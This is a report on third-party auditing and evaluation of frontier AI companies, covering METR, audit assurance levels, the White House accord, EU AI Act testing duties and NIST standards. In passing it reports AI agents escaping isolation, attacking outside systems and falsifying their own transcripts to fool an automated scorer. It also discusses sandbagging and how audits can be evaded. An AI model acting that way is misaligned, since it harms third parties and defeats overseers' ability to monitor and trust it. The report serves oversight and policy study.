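Their powers are very different. American bank examiners work for agencies with the legal power to demand a bank's records, remove its managers and order it to stop an unsafe practice. Gyges exaggerates in writing that bank regulators will send employees to prison, since prosecutors and courts decide that. But a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, drop a question they want to pursue, or decide which of their findings its regulator may read. Within METR's first three months, Anthropic dropped a planned check and removed evidence from a published report.

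METR can tell the public what it concludes, which is one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are generally confidential. Publicity is almost METR's only source of influence, so redactions weaken it more than they would an examiner, who can act on a confidential finding through the regulator. Evaluators without legal powers therefore need stronger publication rights than bank examiners do, and companies have so far granted these only in part.

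METR did not ask to be compared to bank examiners. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its current role at Anthropic is clearly more ambitious, but "outside researchers with good access and the right to complain" would still describe it better than "bank examiners".

### Whether companies act on outside findings

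Even a fully independent evaluator achieves little if the company ignores its findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions about new models. Harvard's Belfer Center provides the best evidence of how companies have responded so far.

Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on leading AI models for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November. The reports, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers narrowed these down to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these,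 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

They then looked for a response by the company. They counted only specific and proportionate measures, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

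The study measures public evidence of a response, so companies may have acted on some of the findings in the 86 per cent. A developer that fixed a jailbreak quietly, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as having done nothing. Some of this surely happened, because AISI and CAISI have both described problems that developers fixed before release. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43 per cent of all findings that posed a significant risk, would still have gone without an adequate response.

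The sample covers many kinds of hazard, so the figure may not hold for hacking. The sample also leaves out findings that evaluators reported only in private. Companies might act on those more often, because they can fix the problem without admitting to it, or less often, because nobody outside is watching.

Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI companies would respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for access, responses, repairs, checks on the repairs and follow-up. The embedded arrangements mostly cover access and publication, the beginning and end of an evaluation. Transluce's published terms, for example, specify in detail who will receive its findings, but include no promise that OpenAI will respond to them publicly. OpenAI could make such a promise with little difficulty,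 and it could withhold technical details while it worked on a fix.

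## Four proposed levels of audit, and the White House accord on external auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI can both say that outsiders evaluate them, but their agreements differ so much that a customer or regulator learns very little from that claim alone. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a common scale for how much an audit can establish. Their paper came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that already evaluate these companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in such audits spreading.

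They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. A public jailbreaking contest would not qualify, because the participants see nothing confidential, and nor would the work of a company's internal audit team.

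"Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 meet this definition, but the proposal focuses on closed models and only partly applies to open ones. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The first three relate directly to cyber threats.

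### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly but still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

Companies run many models at once, and the one an auditor examines may be the best behaved. An audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Companies also change their systems after an audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving a model a new tool.

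Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help cause the same harm when it runs as an agent that splits the work into many small steps. A company may also protect its public product well but its internal systems badly. Thieves who copied a model's weights could run it without the company's filters or monitoring. At least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

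Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's models, software, computing hardware and governance. Hardware matters partly because a company may have used computing power it can't account for in an undisclosed training run. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff follow the written policy. For instance, an auditor judging whether OpenAI was right to let its cyber test continue after the June alert would need the incident records and interviews with the staff involved.

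The case for auditing whole companies is based on examples and on experience in industries such as aviation and finance, since nobody has compared the two kinds of audit at AI companies. The case is still strong for cyber risk, because the Hugging Face attack began inside the developer. Auditing the company is also practical, because its security procedures and decision-making habits change more slowly than its models. A thorough audit takes months, and the developer may replace a model in that time.

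### The four levels

The AI Assurance Levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor must take on trust. The costs below are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions, including written reasoning | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
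| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | White-box access, with tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, a small team examines one system. The team can switch the safety classifiers on and off, run its own tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and do limited red-teaming. It also reads some internal documents and interviews key staff, but accepts most of what the company tells it without checking. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This level of review, which some other professions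 would not call an audit, can find glaring problems but can't detect deliberate concealment, and its conclusions soon go out of date.

AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can remove all the model's safeguards, and they see samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and the company's detailed safety arguments. They repeat some of the company's tests to check the reported results, look for sandbagging, and confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They also interview staff in several departments to find out whether practice matches policy. These methods can expose negligence and cherry-picked results. But the auditors assume their samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud.

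At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope. Several accredited auditors follow it for years, review major decisions as they happen and can question anyone relevant. Cryptographic records of computing use make it hard to hide a large training run. The auditors can detect most concealment if their monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone other than the company has to pay them. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious outsider would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were extremely high.

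AAL-4 is meant for that outsider and assumes that a company with ample resources will use every opportunity to cheat. Independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. The standard of proof comes from arms control, and one suggested use is to check whether the United States and China are complying with a joint agreement on AI safety. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion could succeed.

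The scale mainly covers deception by the company, but OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts to mislead an automated scorer. An AAL-2 auditor sampling an honest company's logs could be misled in the same way. The proposal calls for cryptographic protection of logs only from AAL-3, and for tamper-evident logging across the company only at AAL-4. Tamper-evident logs would reveal later changes but not an entry that was false from the start. Some of these protections are probably worth having well before AAL-3 for companies whose agents can hack.

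#### The levels recommended now

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest that this group could include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They don't say which companies or risks should eventually require the top two levels.

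They placed the best practice at the time at AAL-1, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. They did not rate the embedded arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which began months later. Access alone does not determine the level, because each level also sets conditions for the auditor's methods and independence.

They also want an audit's conclusions to expire. A certificate would state the model version, safeguards and other conditions it depended on, and the auditor would downgrade it if these changed significantly. This would be useful in cases like AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, where Anthropic's partners received a later and more capable version than the one tested. But nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time recertifying minor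 updates.

### Why testing outputs is not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's answers to the inputs they think to try. Since the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited, a rare but serious failure may never come up.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that cause failures instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that its refusal training hides but doesn't remove. By studying the model's internal workings, they may learn why it fails, which helps the developer fix the cause and not just the example they found.

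Casper and colleagues also argue for "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. With it, auditors can work out where to look and whether the developer's own tests were any good. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, because different kinds of access support very different conclusions.

The cyber cases of 2026 support the general argument. AISI could see inside GPT-5.6's safeguards, which may partly explain why it found universal jailbreaks when FAR.AI did not. The Hugging Face investigation is clearer evidence, because the investigators learned about the falsified records only after OpenAI gave them many more transcripts.

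These cases support access to records more strongly than access to weights. Methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are still imperfect, so an auditor with the weights might not be able to tell whether the model was hiding an ability. Logs, incident reports and interviews are easier to interpret, and giving an auditor access to them does not put the model at risk of theft.

### What deeper access costs

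Every additional person or computer with access to a model's weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them. An auditor who works for several companies might carry secrets between them, even unintentionally. Privacy law and export controls also restrict access to some material.

Other industries have ways to manage these risks. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on devices that it monitors. In mergers, "clean teams" see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A newer approach uses secure hardware that lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

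Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. AAL-2 audits of ten companies would cost an estimated $10 million or more in total, while Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its evaluation work with Accenture. The expense would matter more to a small developer, or to a careful one whose competitors refused to be audited.

Qualified people are harder to find. These audits need experts in AI evaluation, security and governance, and many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. People who recently worked for the company could do narrow technical jobs under supervision. This is a reasonable compromise, but a lead auditor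 who relies on a former employee's expertise may be unable to tell when that person is being too lenient with the company.

The small number of clients could also compromise auditors' independence. Financial auditors typically treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their annual fees. A firm would need seven equally large clients to stay below 15 per cent and ten to get down to 10 per cent. There are barely that many frontier developers, so a firm that audited only them would probably exceed these limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, at least unless firms also take on other work.

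Even an audit firm with many clients may go easy on one that can switch auditors next year. The accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard showed how badly audits can fail when auditors depend on a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues therefore called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they assess. They also want an oversight body that can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial auditors.

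### The White House accord

The biggest American commitment to outside audits since then lets the companies hire their own auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which have their own cyber thresholds, did not sign.

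The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber risks, and to ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
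3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the other three, receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord therefore covers both criminal use of AI for hacking and attacks by the models themselves. The board committee is a useful addition because, according to the Belfer Center, companies rarely show they have acted on outsiders' findings. It could also help employees' warnings reach company leaders. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack.

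The accord's commitments are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

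Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the accord as a first step. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that the risks would fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. These positions are compatible if a law follows, but otherwise the accord may make matters slightly worse by giving politicians a reason to wait.

#### The December deadlines

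The accord set no dates. On 3 December, officials from the government's AI task force met the six signatories, with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, taking xAI's place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
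| 31 December 2026 | Set out a plan, with dates, for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check compliance with the accord |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. This could work well if the auditors helped make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write a company's rules is less independent when judging them. The board committees will probably hold their first meetings without audit results. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

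The December wording also makes the auditor's job less clear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", the same task it gives the internal team. An outside firm that monitors models every day is partly running the controls, so someone else would have to audit its work.

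As of 6 December, there was no public report of a company naming an auditor under the accord. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, and the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" may cover them. If it does, both companies could meet the deadline without changing anything.

#### What the accord leaves undefined

Neither Mascellino's summary of the accord nor the White House's December statement gives criteria for passing an audit, sets a minimum level of access for the auditor or requires the results to be published. A three-week test of a company's controls and a three-year examination with access to every record could both satisfy the wording. A company could also withhold a bad result from everyone except its auditor and its board.

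There is also no rule about who may call themselves an auditor. The chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, called this kind of gap a "giant loophole" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*) and asked who would audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by another professional auditor, argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is sound, although established firms would benefit from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. A company has little commercial reason to pay for a thorough audit if its customers can't tell it from a superficial one.

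Much of this would be easy to fix without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report state its scope, what it left out and why, the level of assurance, and the reasons for its conclusions. Companies could give their boards the full report and publish a redacted version. The six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they could adopt these requirements before the first audits begin.

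Penalties are harder to arrange voluntarily. In financial auditing, an auditor who can't get essential evidence may refuse to give a clean opinion, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without good reason. These conclusions would deter a company only if the auditor could publish them. The accord has no penalty for a signatory that misses the 31 December deadline or hires an auditor and ignores the findings. Such a company might still face a lawsuit for misleading the public about its safety, as California alleges OpenAI did.

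## What the EU's rules require of testing

Companies that offer the most advanced models in the European Union have a legal duty to test them. The duty comes from the AI Act, an EU law of 2024, and unlike the White House accord it is backed by fines. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could do widespread harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, from a non-profit's online copy of the Act, lists what the company must do:

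- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attack.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's deadline for models already on the market by that date is 2 August 2027.

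Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough, or whether outsiders must do any of it. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that should settle such questions. Until then, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk.

### What signing the Code changes

The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, according to a partial copy of the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign, and Meta said it would not.

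The Act imposes the same duties on companies whether or not they sign the Code. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies, while other companies have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. Only an official European standard can do that, so the Commission could still fine a signatory that neglected its tests.

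### The standard for cyber tests

The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, names four risks that every signatory must assess. One is cyber offence, which covers enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for unskilled people or by automating the search for vulnerabilities. Another is loss of control, which fits the July incidents better because nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders.

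For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's published safety framework has only two cyber tiers, and GPT-6 Astra is already in the higher one, so on a literal reading OpenAI would need to add a third. The Code lets the company decide where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable. A company with lenient tiers could therefore follow every step and still release a dangerous model, unless the Commission objected.

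The Code is more demanding about the tests themselves, which must be scientifically sound, reproducible and informative about how the model would behave outside the test. Testers must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the attackers they have in mind would, so a company that relied only on tests with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task would probably fall short. Testers must also use methods that reduce the risk of sandbagging, and the company must test its safeguards against jailbreaks and other attempts to disable them.

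Testers also need enough time and access. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, testers should get the model's written reasoning, data on its internal workings, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

### When a company needs outside evaluators

In addition to its own staff's evaluation, a signatory must have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the signatory must have no reason to expect materially greater risk. This exception should cover many smaller models but rarely a new flagship, because models' hacking ability is improving so fast.

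The second exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company can proceed without an outside evaluation, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is the bigger loophole, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the Code doesn't specify how large the allowance should be.

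An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. METR, which takes no payment, has a good claim to meet this test. Accenture's case is less clear, since Anthropic pays it.

After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, but the company chooses who gets access, so someone who finds a jailbreak from an ordinary account isn't guaranteed the same protection.

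### One model, from risk to report

Suppose a signatory is training a model that it expects to be much better at hacking than its earlier ones. Under the Code, it would go through these steps:

1. **Preparation.** The company sets out its tiers and procedures in a safety framework, and finalises it at least two weeks before release. During training it runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance.
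2. **Identification.** Cyber offence is on the list of risks automatically. The company writes scenarios, such as inexperienced criminals using the model to attack a power grid.
3. **Analysis.** It studies past incidents, and its own staff and outside evaluators test the model. It then estimates how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do.
4. **Decision.** The tests put the model in a tier that calls for stronger safeguards than it has. After adding a safety margin for errors in the tests, the company finds the risk unacceptable, so it can't release the model yet.
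5. **Mitigation.** The company adds filters and restricts the model to vetted users. It then has to repeat the identification, analysis and decision, and this time it finds the risk acceptable.
6. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the day of release.

The report must justify the decision to proceed and state what would invalidate that justification. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples let the AI Office see what the model did, not just its score. The company also describes its safeguards, its plans for developing the model over the next six months, and the access that outside evaluators had. It attaches their reports where confidentiality agreements allow. If there was no outside evaluation, it explains why.

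The AI Office gets all this unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report before the release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends its main justification on time. The Code therefore makes it easier to hold a company responsible afterwards, but gives regulators little chance to stop a bad release. The 30-day preview in Trump's executive order comes earlier, though companies can decline it.

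The company must keep monitoring the model after release and, if the model is among its most capable, generally update the report every six months. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to send a first report, or two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and the limit would have started only then, so this kind of deadline does little to make companies detect incidents sooner.

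### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information and to fine companies that give misleading answers, powers that METR's investigators did not have at OpenAI.

If the documents are not enough, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

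*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The article's general power to request compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the testing duties. The Commission may therefore have to evaluate a model and find "serious and substantiated concern" before it can make the company improve its safeguards. It could also accept commitments offered by the company and make them binding.

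Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and let the company respond to preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

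Using these powers well takes skilled staff. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They pointed to the UK's AISI, which had recruited leading researchers by offering unusually high pay for government jobs, although it had no regulation to enforce.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

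The July attacks gave the European Commission an early reason to use its powers. On 9 October, it convened the scientific panel for a special meeting on models escaping human control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

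Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The next step would be formal proceedings, which could end in a fine. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against both companies, possibly that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission had not done so as of 6 December and that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

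### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The companies' best defence may be that the Act doesn't apply to what happened. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that companies use for research before release. The privacy association IAPP's guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. Recital 25, part of the Act's introductory text, applies the exclusion to product research as well as academic work, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy.

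On the other side, Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and the Code calls for risk assessment both before and after release. But these duties may apply only to models that eventually reach the market. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and it would be odd to call their escape testing.

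*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for Apollo Research, makes the more promising argument that a company can put a model into service by using it internally. The Act separately exempts models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, but on Pistillo's narrow reading, a model that helps to develop commercial products would not qualify. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports part of this argument. It explains that when a company builds a model into a system and puts that system into service, the model generally counts as being on the market. The exception for some purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk.

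Even this reading may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Pistillo accepts that testing before any internal use is probably outside the Act. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, so the Commission might have to show that staff were already using it for other work. Location could also matter, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union". Pistillo suggests the Act could still apply if people in the EU used the system's output.

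The Commission has a stronger case over the remaining agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model was already public, so if OpenAI had also released it in the EU by then, the exclusion for testing before release would not apply. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts reject that view for the research model, a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act's testing duties by using it only for research and never releasing it.

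## Standards bodies writing methods for audits and red-teaming

Neither the AI Act nor the White House accord specifies how an auditor should test a model, so standards bodies do most of that work. Their documents cover how to test a model, how an organisation should manage its AI risks, and who is competent to audit. A company that meets a standard for one of these may still do badly on the others.

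If Anthropic had held a certificate for its AI management system throughout the spring of 2026, for example, an auditor would have checked that the company had policies on AI risk, made people responsible for them and reviewed how well they worked. The company could have met those requirements both when AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, which never completed the attack on a simulated industrial control system, and when a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A customer would therefore have learned almost nothing from the certificate about how well either version could hack.

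### NIST and CAISI

NIST's guidance for AI developers is voluntary unless a law or contract requires a company to follow it. NIST's main documents on testing general-purpose models are the AI 800 series, which CAISI's predecessor started, and a newer draft numbered separately.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | How developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse | Second public draft, January 2025 |
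| AI 800-2 | How to run and report automated benchmark tests | First public draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of test results | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | How to measure the help that AI gives people | First public draft, November 2026 |

NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes AI 800-1, which covers risk management, as best practice for developers whose models people might deliberately misuse to cause harm. AI 800-2 covers testing and, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations at developers, customers and third-party evaluators. AI 800-2 explains how to choose a benchmark that fits their purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. This method suits capture-the-flag tasks, which a computer can score, but not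 an expert's week-long search for a jailbreak.

The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026. CAISI asked which of the draft's practices were established, which were still emerging, and when benchmarks are less useful than other tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented its researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. While the document was still a draft, an auditor could borrow its methods but could not use it to pass or fail a company.

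AI 800-3 recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their results. CAISI used generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between AI models from differences between tasks. It applied them to the scores of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. None of the benchmarks tested hacking, but cyber tests have the same problem, where a few very hard tasks can heavily affect a score.

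Monitoring after release is especially important for cyber risk because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. According to NIST, AI 800-4 draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to identify current monitoring practices and difficulties. It is a survey, so a company can't claim to comply with it.

The newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may prove the most relevant to developers' safety frameworks. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Uplift is how much more people can do with a model's help than with a baseline such as an internet search. Amazon's and Microsoft's cyber thresholds refer to help for attackers of low or moderate skill, which a model's own score on a hacking task doesn't measure. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

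NIST has several related projects:

- In August 2026 it published a draft of a general framework for evaluating AI systems in different fields, described in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.
- It has outlined a "zero draft", an early text meant to give standards bodies a starting point, on the same subject. In the outline, NIST has evaluators begin with their objectives, derive requirements from them and only then choose methods. It accepts that some things are testable in theory but not in practice.
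- A testing programme launched in July keeps its test data secret from developers, so that models can't have trained on the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't produce hacking scores at first.
- A draft glossary and classification of attacks on AI systems, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November, concentrates on attacks against agents. Comments close on 18 December.

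CAISSI (formerly CAISI) has also issued key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation. AISI's and OpenAI's incidents in July both began in evaluations, which shows the need for this guidance.

The centre has political as well as technical aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission includes working with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and guarding against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Other governments have so far been willing to build on its drafts, though these aims might make them wary.

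### A guide for new evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a network of government AI institutes that dates from November 2024. Nine countries and the European Union belong to it, including the United States and the United Kingdom. In July 2026, its *Best Practice* (2026) set out voluntary advice for third-party evaluators, building on AI 800-2. The advice covers automated tests that someone else has already designed, because new evaluators will probably run these first.

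The guide advises evaluators to begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then check whether a benchmark measures it, inspecting individual questions where possible, and consider whether models may have seen the answers in training. The guide also warns about saturated tests. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve performance should record each change and its effect. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

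This is sound advice, but the guide leaves out much of what a cyber auditor needs. It excludes red-teaming, safeguard tests, uplift studies, and tests of how models tend to behave. It refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, such as how to configure the sandbox. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is where an auditor's judgement matters most.

### The joint exercise on testing agents

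The network had already studied some of these problems in an exercise it reported in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on hacking, led by the UK's AISI. The participants mainly wanted to learn how testers' choices affect the results, so they didn't name the models and called the two open ones in the hacking strand E and F.

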